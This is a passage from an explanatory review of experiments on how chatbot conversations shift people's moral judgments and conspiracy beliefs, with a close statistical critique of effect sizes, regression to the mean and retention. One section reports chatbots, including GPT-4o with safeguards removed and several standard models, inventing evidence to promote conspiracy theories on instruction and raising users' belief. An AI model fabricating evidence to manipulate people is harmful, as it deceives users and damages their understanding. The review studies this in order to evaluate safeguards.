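The rule-based chatbot may instead have made people more inclined to say no. *Beyond Trolleyology* points out that D mixes respect for moral norms with a general preference for inaction, because the dilemmas include only actions that a norm forbids and none that a norm requires, such as saving a life. After 20 conversations in which a chatbot argued against harmful acts, a person might reject almost any proposal that came next.

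These two explanations overlap. In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) accept that a preference for inaction can be called deontological, since it fits the norm "first, do no harm". But they want to keep it separate from following norms that sometimes require action, because the two lead to different judgments. It matters which one the chatbot strengthened, because someone who only becomes more reluctant to act may also become less willing to help.

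Reversing some of the policies would help to settle this. If the proposal were to abolish the death penalty, people who had come to object more strongly to killing should support it more, while people who had become wary of any change should support it less.

The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy through utilitarian inclination. Lyu and colleagues had expected this too, because people who care about outcomes still disagree about what the outcomes will be. One person may think a gun ban would save lives, and another that it would leave people defenceless against criminals. If both gave more weight to outcomes, they might move further apart while the average stayed the same. But the average would also stay the same if the chatbot had changed nobody's view, so this result can't confirm the explanation.

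Participants rated the policies only once, right after the dilemmas. The two-week retention in the first study is therefore no evidence of how long any change in policy views would last.

### The worry about "moral engineering"

Developers usually give chatbots moral principles to keep them from doing harm. Lyu and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the same principles may subtly change users' moral beliefs, an effect they call covert "moral engineering". They ask who should choose a chatbot's principles, and whether the chatbot should promote them or adapt to each user's moral outlook.

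The experiments justify part of this worry, because they show that a one-sided chatbot can change how people answer a set of dilemmas and that much of the change can last two weeks. But the researchers built each chatbot around a single moral theory and had people discuss 20 cases with it in a row. The effect could be much weaker for someone who asks a consumer chatbot a moral question once a month and gets an answer that mentions both rules and consequences.

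Adapting to each user would not be neutral either. A chatbot that argued from rules with people who already favour rules, and from outcomes with everyone else, might change fewer minds. But it would also tend to confirm what people already believed, which is much of the problem with chatbots that take the user's side.

Developers can also give a chatbot a moral slant without intending to. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, the study mentioned earlier, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They concluded that fine-tuning is probably the source of models' preference for inaction and for answering "no". Users of the rule-based chatbot may have picked up a similar preference for "no", but Cheung and colleagues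 did not test whether people pick it up from ordinary chatbots.

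## Five-minute conversations about everyday wrongs

Lyu and colleagues used dilemmas that few people will ever face. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong asked about smaller wrongs, such as favouring a relative at work. They report that a chatbot changed how people rated these wrongs, that the effect grew over two weeks, and that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. They also suggest that an AI's influence may last longer than other people's. The evidence for an immediate shift is fairly good, but the evidence for the other claims is much weaker.

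### Eight conversations in an hour

The 53 participants were young adults with an average age of 23. They read eight one-sentence descriptions of wrongs. In one, a man loudly tells his wife that the dinner she cooked tastes awful. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and 8 seconds to rate how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again before moving on to the next.

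For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, the midpoint, the chatbot argued for leniency by bringing up motives, pressure or missing information. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, citing foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role or alternatives the person had ignored. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk, for example about whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

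The conversations were in Chinese, and to reduce compliance, the researchers told participants that the experimenter couldn't understand the language. But participants could still have guessed the purpose of the study.

### The ratings

Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again. The table shows their average immorality ratings. Only 26 of the 47 had given a low enough rating for the chatbot to argue for a stricter one.

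| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Right after the conversations, the low ratings rose by 1.25 points and the high ones fell by 0.50. The first figure is imprecise because so few people took part, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.9 points.

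Benjamin Becker, the paper's senior researcher, says in Ming Pao's *AI Era* that five minutes with an AI can alter a person's moral standards. The ratings don't show this, because a person can judge an act differently without changing their standards. The descriptions leave out most of the facts, so participants had to imagine them. Someone who first pictured a manager shamelessly promoting a nephew might, after the chatbot mentioned outside pressure, picture one whose own boss had insisted on it. That person could lower their rating from 8 to 7 without changing their view of nepotism. The follow-up couldn't settle this either because, like Lyu and colleagues' follow-up, it included no new cases.

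### Regression to the mean

A rating reflects a person's settled opinion, but also their mood and how they happened to read the sentence in 13 seconds. Chance has probably helped raise an unusually high rating, so the next one will tend to be lower. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, give the example of patients who seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Many will soon feel better even if the treatment does nothing.

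A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

expected change = (1 − r) × (average rating − first rating)

Here r is the correlation between first and second ratings when nobody tries to change them. If people repeat their ratings perfectly, r is 1 and there is no regression. For the sacrificial dilemmas that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong retested, r was 0.66, and 49% of the ratings changed by at least a point. If the Hong Kong ratings were about as stable, with an overall average of about 6, chance alone would have changed them by

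high ratings: 0.34 × (6 − 7.48) ≈ −0.50

low ratings: 0.34 × (6 − 3.19) ≈ +0.96

The observed changes after two weeks were −0.67 and +1.48. This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from a different kind of case, but it suggests that regression to the mean could account for most of the change.

Regression to the mean is a serious problem for this design because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions in which regression would move them. The small-talk acts included both high and low ratings, whose movements could cancel out, so the nearly unchanged average for those acts doesn't rule out regression.

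The researchers' main measure, a "persuasion index", has the same problem. It is the change in a rating divided by the first rating, and for the acts the chatbot argued about, a change toward the chatbot's position counts as positive. A rating that drifted from 8 to 7 by chance would score +0.125 if the chatbot had argued for leniency, but −0.125 if it had only made small talk.

Yu and Chen showed that such a design can make people appear to conform when they haven't. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces and told them that an average rating from other students was on the screen but invisible. A computer assigned these averages, which were usually above or below the student's own rating. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, they appeared in the standard analysis to conform strongly to averages they had never seen. The effect disappeared once Yu and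 Chen compared faces with similar first ratings.

Regression explained only part of the apparent conformity in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015). Half of the 54 participants saw the group's ratings and the other half didn't. Both halves seemed to conform, but those who saw the ratings did so more.

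### Does the researchers' check solve the problem?

In a supplement, Teng and colleagues split the small-talk acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5, and compared each set with the acts whose ratings the chatbot had tried to push in the matching direction. This sensible remedy supports the immediate effect. Ratings changed more after the persuasive conversations than after small talk, whether the chatbot argued for leniency (p = 0.045) or strictness (p = 0.008). The small-talk ratings hardly moved, perhaps because people remembered the ratings they had given five minutes earlier.

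The check doesn't work for the follow-up, because the researchers looked only at the two weeks after the second rating. In that time, high ratings of the small-talk acts fell (p = 0.005), while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted and was not regression to the mean. But if the small-talk ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the difference between them was shrinking.

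Suppose both sets of acts start with a rating of 7.5. The chatbot lowers one set to 7.0, and the other stays at 7.5. Two weeks later they are at 6.8 and 6.9. As in the supplement, the persuaded ratings have barely moved since the conversation and the others have fallen, but the shift has shrunk from 0.5 points to 0.1.

Measuring how much of the shift lasted requires comparing the whole change, from the first rating to the last, with the same change in the matched small-talk acts. The paper doesn't report this comparison or the averages needed to calculate it. If the illustration above is roughly right, about 0.2 points of the lenient shift and 0.5 of the strict one were left after two weeks. Some of the effect probably lasted, but we can't tell how much from this study. Lyu and colleagues' study is better evidence that such shifts can last two weeks, because they assigned people to opposing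 chatbots at random, so regression should have affected both groups equally.

Even the immediate shift may be only partly due to the direction of the chatbot's arguments. Participants first rated each act in seconds and then, in the persuasive condition, spent five minutes discussing it. A neutral discussion might also have led them to see complications and moderate a hasty rating of 8 or 2. That would be a real change of judgment, but the chatbot wouldn't have steered it. The small talk can't rule this out because it was about unrelated topics such as cats, which gave participants no reason to reconsider the acts.

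The chatbot could have avoided both problems by choosing at random, for every act, whether to argue for a higher or lower rating. It would then have argued for raising half of the high ratings, which regression and moderation would tend to lower. It did choose at random when a rating was exactly 5, but the researchers don't report those cases separately.

### Punishment

The chatbot had a weaker and less consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the acts deserved. The persuasion index for punishment was higher after the persuasive conversations than after small talk (p = 0.026), but the difference was no longer significant two weeks later (p = 0.62). When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings didn't change significantly at any point. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, but only the last figure was significantly higher than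 the first.

Regression to the mean is a more natural explanation than the conversation for at least part of the delayed rise in punishment ratings. It would be strange for a conversation to have no reliable effect on punishment at first but to have one two weeks later. The researchers chose these acts because people had first rated them as only mildly immoral, and someone who rates an act leniently for immorality will often rate it leniently for punishment too.

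Teng and colleagues note that they told the chatbot to change immorality ratings, not punishment, and that people may decide on punishment by a separate process. They therefore describe the effect as specific to moral judgment. But immediately after arguments for strictness, punishment ratings rose by 0.71 points, more than half as much as immorality ratings did. With 26 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect on punishment.

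### Did the effect grow stronger?

The paper's abstract reports that the effect increased over the two weeks. The average ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction, by 0.23 points for strictness and 0.17 for leniency, but neither change was statistically significant. The small-talk average also fell by 0.17 points over the same period.

The claim rests on the reported values of Cohen's d, which do rise, but most of them appear to be a different statistic. For paired ratings, as Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains, one version of d is

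d = average change / standard deviation of the changes = t / √n

where t is the result of the significance test and n is the number of pairs. Most of the printed values match the standard deviation of the changes, the bottom half of the fraction. For example, the paper gives d = 1.576 for the immediate strict shift. If 1.576 is the standard deviation, then t = 1.25 / (1.576 / √26) ≈ 4.04, which gives the reported p of 0.001 after correction for multiple tests. The other values for immorality ratings pass the same check, with one exception. The printed d of 0.18 for the immediate persuasion index matches neither statistic. The reported t(50) = 3.51 comes from 51 pairs, so d should be 3.51 / √51 ≈ 0.49.

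The table compares the printed values with recalculated ones.

| Measure | Printed, right after | Printed, two weeks later | Recalculated, right after | Recalculated, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict shift | 1.58 | 2.27 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Lenient shift | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Persuasion index | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

Two of the three recalculated effects get smaller, and the third hardly changes. The printed numbers rose because people's changes varied more after two weeks than after five minutes, as one would expect. The recalculated effects are still respectable for a five-minute conversation, but part of them may be due to regression to the mean.

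### Did participants notice?

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the chatbot's aim. They infer this from participants' ratings, after each conversation, of how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing it was. Neither rating differed significantly between the persuasive chatbot and the one that made small talk.

These questions don't measure awareness, since a person can notice that a salesman is trying to sell them something and still find him pleasant. What participants meant when they called a chatbot convincing after a chat about pets is also unclear. The non-significant difference in liking among 53 people doesn't show that the two chatbots were equally likeable, because the result is compatible with a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

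The study didn't measure whether participants noticed the chatbot's attempt to persuade them or recognized its effect on their answers. The researchers could have asked at the end whether the chatbot had tried to change participants' ratings, and in which direction. Many may have missed the attempt, since people in the trolley experiments underestimated how much advice had influenced them, though noticing an attempt to persuade is different from recognizing its effect.

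### Does a chatbot's influence outlast other people's?

The researchers contrast their two-week result with an experiment in *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014), where social influence lasted no more than three days. They suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than ordinary human influence, perhaps because a chatbot can tailor its arguments precisely.

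In the earlier experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, Chinese students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. After rating each face, they saw what was supposedly the average rating of 200 other students. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their ratings still leaned towards the group's after one and three days, but not after the longer intervals.

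The students saw only a number on a screen, which is a very weak form of human influence. They got no arguments and had hundreds of faces to remember, while each participant in Hong Kong spent 20 minutes in total discussing four acts with a chatbot. These differences could explain why the chatbot's effect lasted longer, even if a person would have been just as persuasive in the same conversations.

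Huang and colleagues also controlled for regression to the mean, but the Hong Kong follow-up did not, so its two weeks can't fairly be compared with their three days. Yu and Chen report that an apparent effect of conformity to other people at three months disappeared when they made this correction.

A fair comparison would have human and AI advisers give participants the same arguments, then test the participants again later. Landes and colleagues made this comparison in another of their experiments on everyday dilemmas, but without the later test. Participants trusted the human advisers more, but the AI advisers were equally persuasive.

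## Dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

The two moral experiments with a follow-up tracked participants for about two weeks. The main evidence that a chatbot's influence can last for months concerns factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans argue with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed.

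Many psychologists thought that arguing with conspiracy believers was close to hopeless, because people hold such beliefs for the feeling of control, certainty or being special that they give, so evidence hardly matters. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that believers had never heard good enough evidence against their theories. Someone who thinks the US government planned 9/11 may know dozens of details that a sceptical friend has never heard of, and the next believer may rely on different ones. A language model can respond to whichever details a person brings up.

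### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Participants first described a theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who gave a rating of 50 ("uncertain") or higher.

The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of the participants to three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of the theory. The model was given each person's reasons and rating. The other 40% had an equally long conversation with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

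In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The often-quoted figure of 20% is the fall as a share of the starting rating, such as a drop from 80 to 64. By this measure, belief fell by 21% in the first study and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the comparison groups.

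In the first study, 27% of the people who discussed their theory with the chatbot ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the others. Most still leaned towards believing their theory, though with less confidence. The 20% figure doesn't mean that the chatbot talked 20% of believers out of their theory.

The first study's Cohen's d of 1.15 makes the effect look larger than the scale points do. Because everyone had to start at 50 or above, the first ratings were bunched together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. In a later study by the same researchers, it was 15.6 before the dialogue and 24.6 after. Dividing the first study's 16.8-point effect by 24.6 would give a d of about 0.7.

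Choosing people with high ratings can also cause regression to the mean, which made the Hong Kong experiment so difficult to interpret. This is a minor problem here, because the researchers chose the comparison group in the same way and its ratings hardly fell.

The chatbot had less influence on people who cared most about their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by about 6 points more than in the comparison group. The participants were ordinary survey takers, and the researchers note that people who join conspiracy groups or attend their events might be harder to persuade.

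### Ten days and two months later

Costello and colleagues contacted the participants in the first study again after 10 days and after two months. Average belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation at either point. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3. If the comparison group also held steady, retention was close to 100% and probably no lower than

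(16.8 − 2.3) / 16.8 ≈ 86%

This is considerably better than the 59% and 74% that Lyu and colleagues' moral dialogues retained after two weeks.

About 32% of the participants did not answer the two-month survey. They had dropped out at nearly the same rate in both groups, and those who left the chatbot group had started with beliefs similar to those of the people who stayed. We can also work out a pessimistic case. If everyone who dropped out of the chatbot group had gone all the way back to their original belief, and everyone else had kept the full effect, the average shift would be

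0.68 × 16.8 ≈ 11 points

That would still be two thirds of the original effect.

Participants rated the same sentence every time, so some may have repeated a number they remembered. Their ratings of other theories offer a second measure of the effect. In the first study, everyone also rated 15 popular theories, and the researchers excluded any that matched the one a person had discussed. Among the remaining theories that people had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points after the unrelated one. This difference of 6.1 points had shrunk to 5.3 points two months later, 88% of its original size.

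People who had discussed 9/11 also became more doubtful that the moon landing was faked, and their memory of what they had said about 9/11 can't explain that. They may have become warier of conspiracy theories in general. They may also have realized that the researchers favoured scepticism and lowered all their answers a little, although it seems unlikely that many would keep this up for two months. Belief across all 15 theories, including those people had never believed, fell much less. It dropped by 3 points at first and was still 2.5 points lower after two months.

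### Were the chatbot's claims true?

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. The 128 claims are a small sample of what GPT-4 Turbo wrote in more than a thousand conversations.

Only 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The chatbot had instructions to argue against these too. Belief in them did not fall, which differed significantly from the result for false theories. But so few people named a true conspiracy that the margin of error runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so we can't conclude that the chatbot would reliably leave belief in true conspiracies unchanged.

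### Errors in the data

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems while a journal looks into them. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their screening rules in the analysis exactly as the article described, and that an error in merging code had put extra rows into the public dataset. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis, which they said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

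Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original abstract. The number who passed the screening fell from 774 to 748 in the first study and from 1,553 to 1,346 in the second. The researchers still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Science does not appear to have published its own correction yet, and the figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points are from the original article, so they may change slightly.

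The errors are unlikely to have created the effect. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The original researchers have also found the effect repeatedly in new samples. Most of their later estimates, measured against an unrelated conversation, are between 7 and 13 points, so 16.8 is probably somewhat high. Unfortunately, the two-month follow-up comes from the study with the highest estimate.

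### Which part of the dialogue mattered?

The chatbot was polite, patient and well informed, it wrote at length, and people may have thought of it as neutral. Any of these features could have made it persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested them by changing one at a time. They used GPT-4 and randomly assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the procedure.

| Version | People | Average fall in belief |
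|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 points |
| Participants know that the chatbot will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| The conversation is presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| The chatbot informs without trying to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| The chatbot's replies are half as long | 137 | 13.8 |
| The rated sentence leaves out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before explaining their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
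| The chatbot uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts had a clearly different effect from the standard dialogue. In that version, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Belief fell by 3.8 points, but even this may overstate the chatbot's influence, because none of the eight groups talked about an unrelated topic. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in a group that did. If such a group would have shown the same fall in the first experiment, the chatbot without facts had about a quarter of the standard dialogue's effect.

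An earlier version of *Just the facts* reported that the dialogue without facts had no effect. The newer analysis shows a small effect, which is more plausible because being contradicted by an articulate model probably makes some people reconsider, even if it offers no evidence.

This result is quite unlike that of the trolley follow-up, in which advice worked about as well without its arguments. But when the chatbot was told to leave out facts, it also added other material. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the event, such as the victims of 9/11. A believer might find that manipulative, especially one who thinks the government murdered those victims. The researchers acknowledge that their instruction removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and precision. The experiment shows that some part of what was removed matters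 a great deal.

The other features could still matter somewhat, because the study could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect. A friendly tone that added 2 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

Asked what had persuaded them, participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited the chatbot's facts and logic. Their answers fit the experimental result but add little evidence for it, since participants in the trolley experiments were poor judges of what had influenced them.

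The evidence a chatbot presents seems to matter more than whether people think it is an AI. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), some of the 955 participants thought they were talking to a human expert, and their belief fell about as much as that of the other participants. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but the effect was still about 11 points among people whose trust was well below average.

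### A list of facts is not enough

If facts cause most of the drop in belief, a fact sheet might work as well as a conversation. *Just the Facts* tested this in a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, by replacing the dialogue with a single message that responded to the person's own reasons. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full dialogue. After adjusting for the change in belief after unrelated conversations, the single message kept about 79% of the effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may therefore help, but people can change their minds without it.

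Reading a list of facts written for everyone reduced belief much less than talking with a model did. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, surveyed 789 Americans in July 2024, 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump. The researchers counted 472 of them as believing, or possibly believing, a conspiracy theory about the attack. Of these, some discussed it with Google's Gemini, some talked to Gemini about cats and dogs, and others read 15 checked facts about the shooting. The researchers repeated the design in September 2025 with 1,042 people who held conspiracy theories about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk.

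Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking dialogue reduced belief by 7.0 points in the first study and 7.5 in the second. Compared with the fact list, it reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list itself accounted for a reduction of only about 1 point. The list described the event in general, whereas the single message in *Just the Facts* responded to each person's theory. The two results suggest that people need evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing, whether or not they can reply to it.

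The effects may have been smaller than for older theories because few facts were available a few days after each shooting, or because the samples included people who were less sure of their theory. In the Trump conversations, the chatbot used evidence less than it does with older theories. It asked more questions and more often pointed out that nobody yet knew what had happened. Beliefs can evidently shift without much counterevidence, perhaps because the believers also had little evidence so soon after the event.

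The model also wrongly told people in 34 of the Kirk conversations, seven of them with believers, that Kirk had not been murdered. Including or excluding these conversations made little difference to the immediate results. But a model that relies on its training data is least dependable about an event just after it happens, when people most need reliable information.

### Other theories and other believers

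The approach has also worked on beliefs tied to people's politics or prejudices. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested it on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had occurred in the 2020 election. A dialogue tailored to their information and one tailored to their values both reduced confidence in the theory, with no significant difference between them. Both reduced it more than simply telling people that the claim was incorrect, which again suggests that a verdict without an argument has little effect on a factual belief.

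The Anti-Defamation League's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The League, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief compared with two control conditions. They also improved attitudes towards Jews among people whose attitudes had been unfavourable. This shift in attitudes is the closest any of these studies comes to a moral change, because a person's view of a group can depend on what they think its members have done.

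People who seek out a debunking chatbot differ from paid survey participants. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examines data from visitors to a public website set up by the original researchers. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of the theory they had described, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain. There was no comparison group, so regression to the mean may account for some movement in both directions. Visitors were unusually well educated, 68% leaned Democratic, and Dollman suspects that some were trolling. Still, a fall in average belief can include people who became more convinced.

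### Do people become harder to fool?

A person who has learned to doubt one conspiracy theory might also doubt the next one without a chatbot's help. The studies of the Trump and Kirk shootings tested this by asking participants about later events.

Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found a second gunman on his property. The researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about it. Those who had discussed the first attack with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people. The follow-up to the Kirk study was larger, with 872 returning believers, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. About a month after the original conversation, the debunking dialogue had made no detectable difference to beliefs about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy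 theories was 3.3 points lower among those who had that dialogue, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for who had returned.

It is therefore uncertain whether the effect carries over to new events. Neither follow-up asked about the original shooting again, so we can't tell from them how long the 7-point shifts lasted.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people learn to judge news for themselves. Over a month, 67 people sorted news headlines with pictures into real and fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 21% while they used it. But their unaided accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes.

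The researchers suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot. Other possible explanations are boredom and chance differences in the news items people saw, since each person judged only a few per session. People's unaided accuracy before each conversation did not change significantly, so the evidence that they failed to learn is stronger than the evidence that they lost a skill. A chatbot can apparently correct a belief for months without making the person better at evaluating new claims.

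### Chatbots that argue for a conspiracy theory

GPT-4 Turbo was persuasive when its claims were mostly true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested 3,996 Americans to see whether a chatbot allowed to invent evidence would be more or less persuasive. It might be less persuasive because people would notice the lies, or more persuasive because it could say whatever worked best.

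In four studies, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence, as in the first two studies.

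The table shows how much average belief changed right after the conversation.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, the chatbot raised belief about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference, since the standard GPT-4o agreed to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

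Unlike the trolley participants, everyone here gave a rating beforehand, so we can see how much each side changed people's ratings. They also started near the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean could explain little of the change.

Debunking did produce large shifts more often. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and said they had learned more from them. The researchers think these arguments may have seemed more informative because they were more surprising.

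People may find a theory more believable after talking to a chatbot but still be reluctant to support it in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the debunking conversations, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each raised that proportion by only about 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

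### What requiring accuracy can prevent

The instruction to use accurate claims reduced the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two thirds and hardly affected debunking. Some of the reduction came from the 15% of accurate-promotion conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed. Belief fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect.

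The researchers tested the accuracy rule in a separate study rather than randomly assigning people to have the rule or not. Participants in that study were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the second study. These differences make the exact reduction uncertain, but age is unlikely to explain it, because age did not predict how easily people changed their minds.

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, by picking out suspicious details, leaving out the ordinary explanation, or placing two true facts side by side so that they seem connected. In the most accurate quarter of the standard GPT-4o conversations, the chatbot's arguments for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as in the average conversation. Participants evidently responded to material that looked like good evidence and could not easily tell when it was misleading.

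When researchers in the fourth study told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 63% and refused outright in most of the rest. As a result, belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models complied 88% to 97% of the time. Developers can therefore build a chatbot that resists such instructions, though they could presumably also train one to follow them.

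The increases in belief were reversible, at least right away. After each conversation promoting a conspiracy theory, the researchers disclosed that the chatbot might have lied, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the study with the standard GPT-4o, belief then dropped by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation.

This was an unusually favourable setting for a correction. The second chatbot could read the whole earlier conversation, and participants had just confirmed that they understood they had probably been exposed to false claims. Someone misled at home would probably get neither kind of help. The researchers could not ethically leave people with the false beliefs for two months, so we don't know whether those beliefs would last as long as the corrected ones did.

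### Facts can be checked, but moral verdicts can't

Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so the researchers could work out which chatbots were misleading people. An automated fact-check classified 91% of participants' theories in the first three counter-test studies as false and 2% as true. For most participants, then, a lower belief rating was more accurate.

Nobody can score the bridge case this way. Two people may agree that pushing the stranger would kill him and save five others, but disagree about whether it would be right. Many philosophers think one of them is mistaken, but they have no record to consult to find out which. If a chatbot moves someone's approval of pushing from 30 to 45, we can't tell from the size of the shift whether the person's judgment has improved.

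A rule that requires accuracy would also offer less protection in a moral conversation than in one about a conspiracy theory. "Five people will die if you do nothing" and "you would be using a man's body to stop a trolley" are both true, and a chatbot could argue for either verdict without making a false claim. To mislead someone about a conspiracy theory using only true facts, a chatbot has to leave out facts that would change the conclusion. In a moral argument, it is much harder to say which considerations a fair adviser must include and how much weight each deserves.

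The two-month result may not carry over to moral judgments either. One common argument for a moon landing hoax is that the American flag seems to wave where there is no wind. A believer who learns that the flag hung from a horizontal rod can look this up a month later and confirm it. Someone persuaded by a chatbot that it is right to push the stranger can't confirm that judgment by looking it up, and may soon meet a friend who finds it appalling. But no new fact can prove the judgment wrong, so it might last.

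Many everyday moral questions are partly factual, and the conspiracy studies are a better guide to that part than the trolley experiments. A person who supports the death penalty only because they think it deters murder might change their mind if a chatbot showed them good evidence that it doesn't, but someone who supports it because they think murderers deserve to die could accept that evidence and have no reason to change their view.

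## Donations, daily decisions and weeks of exposure

People can change their minds about whether an act is wrong without changing what they do. Someone may tell a researcher it is wrong to keep money a charity could use to save lives, and then keep the money. Nearly all the experiments described so far measured what people said, usually minutes after a single conversation. A few recent studies measured what people did with real money, what they reported doing over the following weeks, and how much their opinions changed when a chatbot argued with them for two months. Most of these studies are about charity or politics, so they give only indirect evidence about moral advice.

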